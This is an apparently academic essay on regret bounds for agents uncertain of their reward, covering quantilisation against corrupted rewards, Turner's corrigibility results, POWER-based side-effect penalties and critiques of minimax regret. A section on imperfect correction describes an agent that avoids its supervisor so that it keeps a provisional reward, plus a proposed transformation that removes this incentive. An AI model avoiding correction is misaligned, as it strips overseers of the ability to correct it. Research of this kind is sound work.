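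In most environments an agent can't get much reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues extend the method to policies that move around. The agent looks for policies that each draw on a separate group of states, because sampling among high-scoring policies doesn't help if they all get their reward from the same corrupt state. In a group of m states, each state must contribute at least δ/m to the policy's average reading. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to the size of its group. If the groups contain N states in all, regret per step is at most 1 − δ × (1 − q/N). Time spent travelling weakens this bound. If the agent can spend only a tenth of its time in rewarding states, δ can be at most 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9. The method is also impractical because it requires an estimate of the value of every stationary policy.

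### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt and showed a reward of 1 when its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9 each, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two forms of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One form took a random action 10 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The other, called softmax, could take any action but favoured those with higher estimates. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

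| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an average reading of about 0.92 in all three set-ups because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents had similar readings, between 0.84 and 0.98, so it was impossible to tell from the readings alone which agents were doing well. The quantilising agents' true rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. An agent that commits to a single tile would be expected to vary this much, because it earns either about 0.9 or almost nothing.

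The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, but with one goal tile that threshold did worst. The grid doesn't satisfy the formula's assumption, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1. But the three thresholds should still have given the same result, since only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile have observed rewards above 0.2. With one goal tile, choosing evenly between it and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45 on average. The agents that earned 0.133 and 0.049 can't have been choosing evenly, so their results are poor evidence about the method as defined. The results with two and four goal tiles are mostly close to the 0.6 and 0.72 that an even choice would give.

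### Why randomising helps here

Under total uncertainty, an agent randomises because it has no reason to prefer any room, and it can lose more as the number of rooms grows. Extra rooms help when corruption is limited. With one false reading, going from 100 rooms to 1,000 reduces the bound on regret from 0.19 to 0.06. Most high readings are correct, so a random choice among them is probably a good one, and the adversary can't predict which room the agent will choose.

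Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first means that no particular list is reliably slow. They add that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random, but this is true only if the faults are unrelated to the readings. If a broken sensor in a randomly chosen room always reads 1 and the other rooms read less, a maximising agent will still go to that room every time. More options can make this worse. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed errors, the average overestimate grows without limit as the number of candidate responses increases if a system picks the highest-scoring one, but stays finite under a randomised rule.

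Taylor's original guarantee has the same basis. Drawing from the top tenth of a distribution makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so, as MIRI reports, the expected loss is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into a score that the agent can see and a hidden part that it can't, and uses human demonstrations as the base distribution. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and averages 0.01 in the demonstrations, the top tenth has an average hidden loss of at most 0.1. But if hidden gains of any size are also possible, the average loss may be small only because large gains offset large losses, and the top tenth might contain only the losses. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the demonstrations exactly has any guarantee.

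Carey also tested quantilisation in three simulated environments where maximising the visible score leads to bad behaviour. In one, the agent controls a hopping robot, and the score rewards leaning forward, so the maximising agent leans until it falls over. Quantilising agents had higher true performance than the maximising agent in all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, when they copied the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only environment where the theory gives a guarantee. Carey notes that a trained agent has only a sample of demonstrations and copies it imperfectly, so its performance can fall below the guarantee.

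## What changes if the agent can be given its true goal later?

All the guarantees so far are for agents that nobody corrects. In the same appendix as his bound of one half, Turner considers an agent that follows its initial policy for t steps, and then a supervisor replaces it with an optimal policy for the true reward function. He calls this perfect corrigibility, meaning that the supervisor can give the agent any policy. The agent's worst-case loss can then be far below one half if its early moves don't destroy the options it will need later.

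### Why the half bound no longer applies

The pairing argument works only if the agent behaves the same way under r and −r. If the agent is corrected at step t, it does so only for the first t steps. After that, it maximises r in one case and −r in the other.

We can repeat the argument with this change. Let gap(s) be the difference between the best and worst values obtainable from state s under r. Let s₀ be the starting state and sₜ the state in which the correction finds the agent. When we add the agent's values under r and −r, the rewards from the shared steps cancel. The best value from sₜ under −r is minus the worst value under r, so the later rewards add up to γᵗ × gap(sₜ). An agent that knew the reward from the start would get gap(s₀) from the two cases together. Therefore

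average proportional regret over r and −r = ½ × (1 − γᵗ × E[gap(sₜ)] / gap(s₀)).

This average is a lower bound on the worst case. If the correction never comes, γᵗ is effectively zero and the bound is again one half. It is also one half in a locked room, where the remaining gap is zero however soon the supervisor arrives. But if the agent still has its full gap at step t, the bound is only ½ × (1 − γᵗ), or 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and t = 20.

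### What reversible moves guarantee

Turner proves an upper bound for agents that can undo what they have done. Suppose that, wherever the agent may be after t steps, it can certainly get back to its starting state within another k steps. Then for every reward function,

proportional regret ≤ 1 − γ^(t + k).

The proof compares the corrected agent with a slower one that follows the same initial policy for t steps, returns to the start at step t + k, and then begins the optimal policy. The corrected agent does at least as well, because it acts optimally from step t.

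Write n for t + k, and let G be the slower agent's expected discounted reward during the first n steps, multiplied by 1 − γ as usual. Its value is G + γⁿ × best. To find a lower limit for G, imagine an agent that repeats these n steps for ever. Its value is

G + γⁿ × G + γ²ⁿ × G + … = G / (1 − γⁿ).

This can't be below the worst achievable value, so G is at least (1 − γⁿ) × worst. The slower agent therefore satisfies

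value ≥ (1 − γⁿ) × worst + γⁿ × best

regret ≤ (1 − γⁿ) × (best − worst),

and dividing by the gap gives the result. If the agent gets back early, the cycle is shorter and the bound improves. (Turner's own algebra divides by a quantity that is zero when the repeating agent happens to be optimal. The version above avoids this.)

The bound depends only on the discount rate and the total number of steps:

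| Discount rate γ | Bound for t + k = 2 | Bound for t + k = 20 | Bound for t + k = 100 | Largest t + k with a bound below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.99997 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 692 |

If a supervisor intervenes after 10 steps and the agent then needs at most 10 more to get back, the worst-case loss is at most 18 per cent of the gap when γ = 0.99.

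A small example from Turner shows that the bound can't be lowered in general. The agent starts in a state worth 0. It can move to a state worth 1, where it can stay, or to a state worth ½, from which it must return to the start. The initial policy moves to the state worth ½, and the correction comes one step later, so t and k are both 1. With γ = 0.9, the best value is 0.9, and the worst is about 0.237, from moving between the start and the state worth ½ forever. The corrected agent gets 0.774. It loses 0.126 of the 0.663 gap between the best and worst values, which is 19 per cent, or exactly 1 − 0.9². The bound is tight here because the worst policy repeats the agent's mistake.

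Turner's bound holds for any initial policy that lets the agent return to where it started, even a badly chosen one. A better policy can have lower worst-case regret. In the earlier two-state environment, where the agent can stay or move at every step, staying until the correction gives a worst-case proportional regret of 1 − γᵗ. Tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to stay or move halves this. With γ = 0.99 and t = 20, the halved regret is about 0.09, which equals the lower bound from the pairing argument.

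### Environments where every state can be reached

*REGAL* (2012) calls an MDP communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. Turner proves that in a communicating MDP with γ = 1, any initial policy followed by a perfect correction has zero proportional regret under every reward function. This is because only the long-run average reward counts at γ = 1. The agent can keep trying to reach any state from any other until it succeeds, so the best long-run average is the same from every state, and a finite number of bad steps doesn't affect it.

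Turner conjectures that for any ε > 0, there is a discount rate γ < 1 at which worst-case proportional regret is less than ε. His bound for reversible moves doesn't settle this, because it applies only when the agent can return within a fixed number of steps. If the agent has to return through a door that opens with probability 1/2 on each attempt, no fixed number of steps guarantees a return.

The expected return time is enough, however. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) defines a communicating MDP as one whose diameter D, the longest expected travel time between two states, is finite. Let N be the random number of steps until the slower agent is back at the start. The proof above still works if we replace γⁿ with the expected value of γᴺ. That expectation is at least γ raised to the expected value of N, because the curve γˣ bends upwards, and the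 expected value of N is at most t + D. So

proportional regret ≤ 1 − γ^(t + D).

Since neither t nor D depends on γ, the right-hand side approaches zero as γ approaches 1, which proves the conjecture. If t and D are both 10, a discount rate of 0.9995 keeps the loss below 1 per cent. If the stiff door is the only obstacle, the expected return time is 2 and the bound is 1 − γ^(t + 2).

The agent doesn't always need to be able to return to its starting state. Suppose the doors from the hall still lock, but there is an open door between rooms A and B. The agent can't go back to the hall, but it can still move to the better room after a later correction, and the largest possible proportional regret is 1 − γᵗ. *REGAL* calls such environments weakly communicating, meaning that, apart from some states the agent is bound to leave for good, it can get from every state to every other. The best long-run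 average reward is again the same from every state.

### An irreversible first move

If the rooms lock, a correction after the first move comes too late. Turner gives an example in which the first move leads permanently to one of two states, and the reward set contains a function favouring each state. He states that every policy then has a worst-case proportional regret of 1, the maximum, for any γ above zero and any correction after the first move. In the two-room hall, an agent that enters room A and learns one step later that the reward is (0, 1) has already lost all the reward that depended on its choice.

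This claim is true only of deterministic policies, which are the ones Turner's definition allows. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, the worst case is one half. That is also the minimum without a correction, so the correction has no value here.

The example also depends on the agent having to choose early. If it can wait in the hall, it has nothing to undo, so k is zero and waiting has a proportional regret of at most 1 − γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, waiting is the minimax policy whenever the correction is due within 68 steps. For later corrections, always waiting becomes too risky because the hall may be the worst place. With a correction at step 100, the agent does best to wait with probability 0.44 and otherwise choose either room with equal probability. Its worst-case proportional regret is then 0.56, compared with 0.63 if it always waits.

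The same obstacle exists when the agent can see its rewards but doesn't know how its environment works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two environments. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the second to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, these rewards are swapped. Whatever the agent does, its total regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) rule out such traps by assuming that the environment is recoverable, and prove that worst-case regret then grows more slowly than time. The test for recoverability closely resembles Turner's set-up. It compares an agent that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the optimal one with an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start. Longer horizons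 make recovery easier because the agent has more time to make up for its mistakes.

Some definitions of regret leave out the loss from an irreversible mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that if we measure regret only from the state the agent has reached, an agent in a permanently bad state counts as successful, since all its remaining actions are equally good. An agent locked in the wrong room would therefore have no regret. The paper's remedy is to let the agent ask for help. In the hall, one correct answer reduces the regret to zero if the agent gets it at the doors, but it doesn't help a step later, when the agent is already locked in a room.

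### From the worst case to the average

Turner next abandons the worst-case criterion. He first proves that worst-case proportional regret equals the largest average proportional regret under any prior, as is also true of ordinary regret, so minimising it means trying to protect against every possible prior. He takes the irreversible example to show that this demand is too strict even with perfect correction.

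His argument is weaker if the agent can randomise, because the criterion then recommends a policy, though the policy can still be odd. Suppose one door leads to room A and another leads to a corridor with doors to nine more rooms. All the doors lock behind the agent, and the correction arrives one step after its first choice, so an agent in the corridor can still pick the best of the nine rooms. For γ close to 1, each of the first two doors has a worst-case proportional regret of about 1, because room A may be the worst of the ten rooms or the only one with any reward. The minimax policy is to choose between these two doors with a fair coin toss, even if the corridor had nine hundred rooms. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected long-run reward per step is 0.5 for room A, 0.9 for the corridor and 0.7 for the coin toss.

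The average-case objective prefers the corridor. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that has a probability distribution over reward functions and learns the true one at a random time t. They show that the expected value of its policy is

(1 − γ) × E[Σ γⁱ × r̄(sᵢ)] + E[γ^(t + 1) × POWER(sₜ)],

with the sum running from step 0 to step t. The first term is what the agent collects before the correction, according to the average reward function r̄. The second measures how well placed it is afterwards. They define POWER as

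POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[best discounted total from s − r(s)],

where the expectation runs over the possible reward functions. This is the average value that an agent could get from s onwards if it knew its reward function, leaving out the current step, which it can no longer influence. In the example, POWER is 0.5 in room A and 0.9 in the corridor.

If the supervisor has the same chance p of arriving at every step, the agent can find its best initial policy by solving an ordinary MDP. In each state s it receives the reward

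(1 − p) × r̄(s) + p × E[best discounted total from s],

and the discount rate is (1 − p) × γ. With probability p the agent learns the true reward function in s and acts optimally from there, and otherwise it collects the average reward and carries on. In general, planning with hidden information is PSPACE-hard, which means that researchers know of no efficient method, but MDPs can be solved efficiently.

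An equivalent version takes the average reward and subtracts a penalty for losing the ability to pursue other goals, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The weight on the penalty is p/(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches zero, although Turner's thesis says it goes to infinity. A limit of zero agrees with the theorem, since an agent that nobody will ever correct can do no better than maximise the average reward.

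Turner and his co-authors tested the objective in two small gridworlds with a correction at step 10. In both, the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal tile, but the quickest route has a side effect. In one world the agent pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other it bumps into a person. They compared an agent that maximises the goal reward with one that is also penalised whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of randomly drawn reward functions.

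When the true reward function penalised the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points more than the other agent in the crate world and 495 more in the world with the person. When the true function was the negation of that one, it scored only 2 and 20 points less, respectively. No initial policy could do well under both functions without a correction, but the cautious agent came close because it had left the crate in a position that let the agent pursue either goal. Across 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, the cautious agent did better on 78 per cent in the crate world but on only 49 per cent in the world with the person, and Turner says he is unsure why.

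Using averages brings back two difficulties that proportional regret avoids. Someone has to specify the probability distribution, which Turner acknowledges is hard. The objective also adds up ordinary values, so it depends on the units of each candidate reward function.

### When correction is imperfect or unwelcome

Turner calls his definition of corrigibility optimistic because it assumes that a supervisor could install an optimal policy for any reward function, which he considers obviously unrealistic. Errors in the correction add to the regret. If the agent waits in the hall for 20 steps at γ = 0.99 and the supervisor then sends it to the wrong room one time in ten, the worst-case proportional regret rises from 0.18 to 0.26.

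The agent may also act to avoid correction, or wander out of the supervisor's reach. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep its options open may prevent people from correcting it. Their model can't represent this because they assume the time of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Whether the agent has a reason to resist depends on what it maximises. An agent that maximises the expected *true* reward can only gain from learning it. But suppose the designer gives the agent a provisional reward function, (1, 0), to maximise, and there is an open door between the rooms. The agent settles in room A and gets a provisional reward of 1 per step. If the supervisor then makes it move to room B, that reward falls to 0, so the agent does better by avoiding the supervisor.

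*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing the reward function and discount rate to remove this incentive. First, the designer lets the agent reject any update to its goal without penalty. Under the original goal, the agent then has no reason to avoid updates by other means, such as hiding or disabling a switch. Second, the designer replaces the original goal with one under which the agent maximizes only its immediate reward. The reward for each action is its predicted value under the original goal, assuming the agent will reject updates, but the new goal gives the agent no reason to actually reject them. The agent therefore takes the same actions as before but accepts updates.

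The transformation stops the agent from resisting correction, but not from making irreversible moves. With the provisional reward function (1, 0) and locked rooms, the transformed agent would still go straight into room A, then accept the correction when it was too late to follow it.

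## Is minimax regret the right standard under total uncertainty?

Minimax regret is one of several rules for choosing a policy without knowing the reward. In the two-room hall, the others rank the fair coin and "always A" equally.

Wald's rule (maximin), which compares policies by their lowest value, ties them all because the rewards may be 0 everywhere. Averaging gives a tie too if the prior is symmetric, meaning that rooms worth a and b are exactly as likely as rooms worth 1 − a and 1 − b. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951, a weighted average of a policy's best and worst values. That doesn't help either, because every policy does equally well when both rooms are worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and no reward in the hall, the figures are:

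| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value | Average value, symmetric prior | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### Does the coin toss achieve anything?

If the agent thinks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, "always A" and the coin each give it a one-half chance of ending up in the better room. A sceptic could conclude that the last column of the table is an artefact, since the agent faces the same gamble either way.

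But the one-half chance from "always A" depends on the agent's beliefs. If whoever built the rooms tends to put the better one behind the second door, the true chance is lower. Tossing the coin gives a one-half chance under either reward function, whatever the builder tends to do. An agent with a symmetric prior loses no expected value by tossing the coin, because every policy has the same expected value, so minimax regret is a sensible way for it to break the tie. An agent that is 90 per cent sure that A is better does lose expected value, because it expects to reach the better room 90 per cent of the time by entering A and only half the time by tossing the coin.

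Some rules that don't compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight also favour the coin. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn rewards in familiar situations and then act in new ones without seeing any reward. Its algorithm repeatedly draws N reward functions from the agent's beliefs and improves the policy's average value under the k functions that are worst for that policy. Setting k equal to N gives ordinary averaging, and making k much smaller than N approaches maximin. Suppose that N is 2, k is 1, γ is close to 1 and each draw is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The coin then scores 0.5 and "always A" scores 0.25, because "always A" gets nothing whenever the two draws differ. If the all-zero reward function is also possible, the coin still scores higher for any finite N, but its lead shrinks towards zero as N grows.

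Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when a safe option is available. In one of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' tests, an agent earns 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, or a guaranteed 0.25 for an eleventh action that amounts to asking for help. When they showed pictures of clothing to an agent that maximised its predicted reward, it asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. If there are n possible guesses and at most one is correct, a maximin agent always asks for help, since every guess might be wrong. Asking has a worst-case regret of 0.75 and a random guess has 1 − 1/n, so a minimax regret agent asks only if there are more than four possible guesses. With ten digits, agents following either rule would ask for help.

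### Options that the agent never takes

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options minimax regret recommends. Suppose option A gives a reward of 6 under one reward function and 0 under another, and option B gives 0 and 5. Then a third option, C, becomes available.

| Option | Payoffs | Worst-case regret without C | Worst-case regret with C |
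|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 0 and 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | −1 and 8 | – | 7 |

Adding C to the options switches the minimax regret choice from A to B. Rankings under maximin and expected value can't reverse this way, because both rules score each option by its own payoffs.

Allowing the agent to randomise removes this reversal. A mixture of A and C can match B under the first reward function and beat it under the second, so the agent never uses B once C is available. But the agent's choice between two options can still depend on what else is available. If the options have rewards (6, 0) and (4, 5) under the two reward functions, the agent takes the first with probability 2/7. Adding an option with rewards (0, 6) reduces that probability to 1/7, although the agent never takes the new option.

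Under one of the axioms in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013), an added option has no effect on the ranking of the others unless it beats all of them in some possible case. C does, because its payoff of 8 is higher than any payoff from A or B. C therefore affects how much the agent could miss, which is what regret measures.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, rejects Chernoff's objection. He argues that an agent wants to do well with the options it actually has, so its choice need not be consistent with what it would have chosen from a different set. He also points out that Chernoff appealed only to his own sense of what was reasonable and did not argue that minimax regret leads to worse results. In his view, a rational agent without probabilities only has to avoid dominated options,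 those for which another option is never worse and sometimes better, and minimax regret is one reasonable way to choose among the rest.

This makes minimax regret permissible but not obligatory. Manski's reply also works better for a real building, where the set of doors is fixed, than for a model of it, where the designer chooses which doors to include. If the designer leaves out C because no sensible agent would take it, the recommendation changes from B to A.

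The alternatives also have faults. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight desirable properties and reports that none of the common rules has them all. His own rule, an iterated form of minimax regret, has all eight only in problems that meet certain conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reports that Hurwicz took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff, while later writers have used those in John Milnor's *Games against Nature*.

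One such property is independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to stay indifferent when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third option. Suppose that only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. Maximin gives "always A" and "always B" the same score, 0. Then suppose a fair coin decides whether to replace the chosen policy with "always B". The first option becomes a coin toss between the rooms, whose lowest value is 0.45, while the second is still "always B" and scores 0. Minimax regret still ranks the two options equally, provided the same replacement applies to every option on the menu. Ranking by expected value satisfies independence and doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, but it needs a prior.

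### Plans that the agent would later abandon

Because regret depends on the available options, an agent may change its mind as its earlier choices remove some of them. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses this to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The numbers below are one example that satisfies the paper's conditions.

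| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Worst-case regret on day 1 | Worst-case regret on day 2, remaining plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 6 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day the student decides to play now and study tomorrow. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two remaining plans, playing again has the lower regret, so she never studies, even though she has learned nothing about the exam that justifies changing her plan.

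The remedy is to keep measuring regret against the original menu, including the plans that are no longer possible. Studying on the second day then still has a regret of 3, and playing still has a regret of 4. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that does this and learns nothing along the way never reverses its preferences. Each plan's regret stays the same, so a plan that was best on the full menu is still best on a shorter one. The result fits an agent under total uncertainty well, because that agent also learns nothing about its reward.

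However, Halpern and Leung consider only deterministic plans. Suppose the agent in the hall has tossed its coin and got "A", but hasn't yet opened the door. If it applies the rule again, entering A has a worst-case regret of 0.9 and another toss has 0.45, so it tosses again, and would keep tossing forever. To avoid this, it has to commit to the result of the first toss.

Reversals can return when evidence arrives. Halpern and Leung (2013) propose giving each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1 and minimising the largest product of weight and expected regret. After each piece of evidence, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to that evidence, then rescales them so that the largest is 1. With enough evidence about a stable process, only the true hypothesis keeps any weight, and the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected value.

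The adviser who is right about the better room 90 per cent of the time provides a test. If both reward functions start with weight 1 and the adviser says "A", the weight of (1, 0) stays at 1 and that of (0, 1) falls to 1/9. An agent that enters A with probability p then has weighted proportional regrets of 1 − p and p/9. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.9, so the agent ignores good advice one time in ten. The last column below shows each procedure's worst-case regret before the adviser speaks.

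| How the agent decides | Probability of following the advice | Worst-case proportional regret |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, with a plan fixed before the advice | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted regret, applied after the advice | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Minimax regret, applied after the advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weights recover most of what the agent loses by deciding late, but committing to a plan beforehand is better. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that their rule is inconsistent over time, and cite a proof by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that essentially every rule other than maximising expected utility has this problem. Without evidence the weights never change, so under total uncertainty an agent that starts with equal weights follows minimax regret exactly.

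### Which rewards count as possible?

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so its recommendations depend heavily on the limits of the reward set. If the designer raises the upper limit on room B's reward from 1 to 3, the agent's probability of entering A falls from one half to one quarter under absolute regret, however unlikely the high values are. Proportional regret avoids this because it doesn't depend on the size of the stakes.

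Proportional regret doesn't help when the uncertainty is about which features matter. Suppose the agent must permanently set a lamp to on or off as it enters room B. If the model treats "B with the lamp on" and "B with the lamp off" as separate states, total uncertainty lets their rewards differ, and the hall now has three destinations. The minimax policy then enters A with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the lamp is irrelevant and A is the better room, the agent loses 2/3 of the achievable value instead of 1/2.

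Even under total uncertainty, someone therefore has to decide which differences between states might affect the reward, so the standard is less neutral than it sounds. The same choice arises for an agent with a prior, but it matters less if the prior treats the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed. All three destinations then have the same expected reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer either description.

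### When minimax regret guarantees success

The best general argument for the rule comes from research on training agents in simulated environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary design the mazes in which an agent practises. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward can build mazes with no route to the goal, from which the agent learns nothing. These mazes resemble the all-zero reward function, which makes every policy equally bad. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from building them. In the experiments, agents trained against the regret-maximising adversary did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random mazes or against the reward-minimising adversary.

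They also prove that every minimax-regret policy succeeds in every case where success is possible, provided that some policy does so. The theorem assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of payoffs within either class.

The proof compares regrets with the gap, C. A policy that succeeds whenever it can is always in the same class as the best policy, so its regret is always below C, and the minimax regret must be too. A policy that fails where success was possible has a regret of at least C, so it can't be minimax-optimal.

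Maximin and averaging don't have this property. Suppose one policy scores 0 in both of two cases and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where only the 100 counts as a success. An agent using maximin chooses the first policy because its worst case is better, and so never succeeds. In a second example, from Dennis and colleagues, a steady policy scores 75 in all five possible cases, which counts as a success, and each of five risky policies scores 100 in four cases and 0 in the fifth. Under any prior, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more, so an agent that maximises expected value chooses a risky policy and can fail. The steady policy has a worst-case regret of 25, compared with 100 for each risky one.

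This second example works only if the agent can't randomise. An even lottery over the five risky policies has an expected payoff of 80 in every case, so its regret is 20, lower than the steady policy's 25, although it fails one time in five. A lottery's expected payoff can lie between the payoffs of success and failure, which violates the theorem's first assumption. A weaker guarantee still holds, because a lottery that fails with probability q in a case where success was possible has a regret of at least q × C. The minimax regret is no larger than the wider of the two spreads, so for a lottery that achieves it, q is at most that spread divided by C, which here is 25/75, or one third. If all successes are worth the same and so are all failures, the bound is zero.

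The theorem gives no guarantee when the reward set contains an opposed pair. If values are scaled so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0 under each reward function of the pair, a policy worth v under one is worth 1 − v under the other. A policy can therefore succeed under both only if a value of one half or less can count as a success. Successes then range from at most one half up to 1, a spread of at least one half, while the gap between success and failure is at most one half. The theorem requires the gap to be larger than the spread. The best argument for minimax regret therefore applies to agents with partial knowledge of their reward, not to agents under total uncertainty.

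### Comparing the agent with a baseline

The half bound depends on comparing the agent with the best policy for the true reward function. If there is already a policy in use, the designer can ask instead how much the agent might lose by replacing it. Let b be the visit distribution of this baseline. Then

loss against the baseline = r·b − r·d.

An agent that copies the baseline has the same visit distribution, d = b, so it loses nothing under any reward function. Any agent with a different distribution loses something under at least one reward function. Since b and d each sum to one, the baseline must spend more time than the agent in some state s. If the reward is 1 in s and 0 everywhere else, the agent loses b(s) − d(s). For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is the total variation distance between b and d.

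Lei, Sahoo and Wager (*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, 2023) define this criterion, along with maximin and minimax regret, for choosing medical or social treatments when trial participants may not be typical. They call it max-min gain because it maximises the smallest improvement over the baseline. They regard it as natural when there is a clear status quo, and minimax regret as usable when there isn't a strong one. Under total uncertainty, max-min gain recommends copying the baseline exactly.

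An agent guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline can still do badly if the baseline is poor. The agent's regret equals the baseline's regret plus its loss against the baseline, so a copy of "always A" still risks all of the achievable value. Max-min gain can also be extremely conservative. Suppose the baseline always enters B, A might be better by as much as 1, and B might be better by at most 0.01. Under max-min gain, the agent stays with B to avoid a possible loss of 0.01, while under minimax regret with γ close to 1, it enters A 99 per cent of the time.

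An agent that knows something about the reward can safely depart from the baseline. In apprenticeship learning, the baseline is an expert the agent observes. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng assumed in 2004 that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Under this assumption, an agent that matches the expert's discounted total for every feature earns as much as the expert, whatever the weights, even if it visits different states.

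Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed in 2007 how an agent can do better than the expert if the designer also knows which features are good. The weights are then non-negative and can be scaled to add up to one, so the guaranteed gain is the agent's smallest improvement on any feature. If the expert washes three dishes and sweeps two rooms an hour, and the agent can wash four and sweep four, the agent gains at least 1 however the owner values the two jobs. Under total uncertainty, every state is in effect a separate feature, and the agent can't spend more time than the expert in every state, so no gain is certain.

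Copying has to be very accurate for the guarantee to mean much over a long period. If an agent departs from the baseline's action with probability ε at each step, and a single mistake can take it permanently to states that the baseline never visits, the largest loss is

γε / (1 − γ + γε).

With γ = 0.99 and one mistake in a hundred steps, this is almost 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1. Reducing the mistakes to one in ten thousand steps lowers it to about 0.01.
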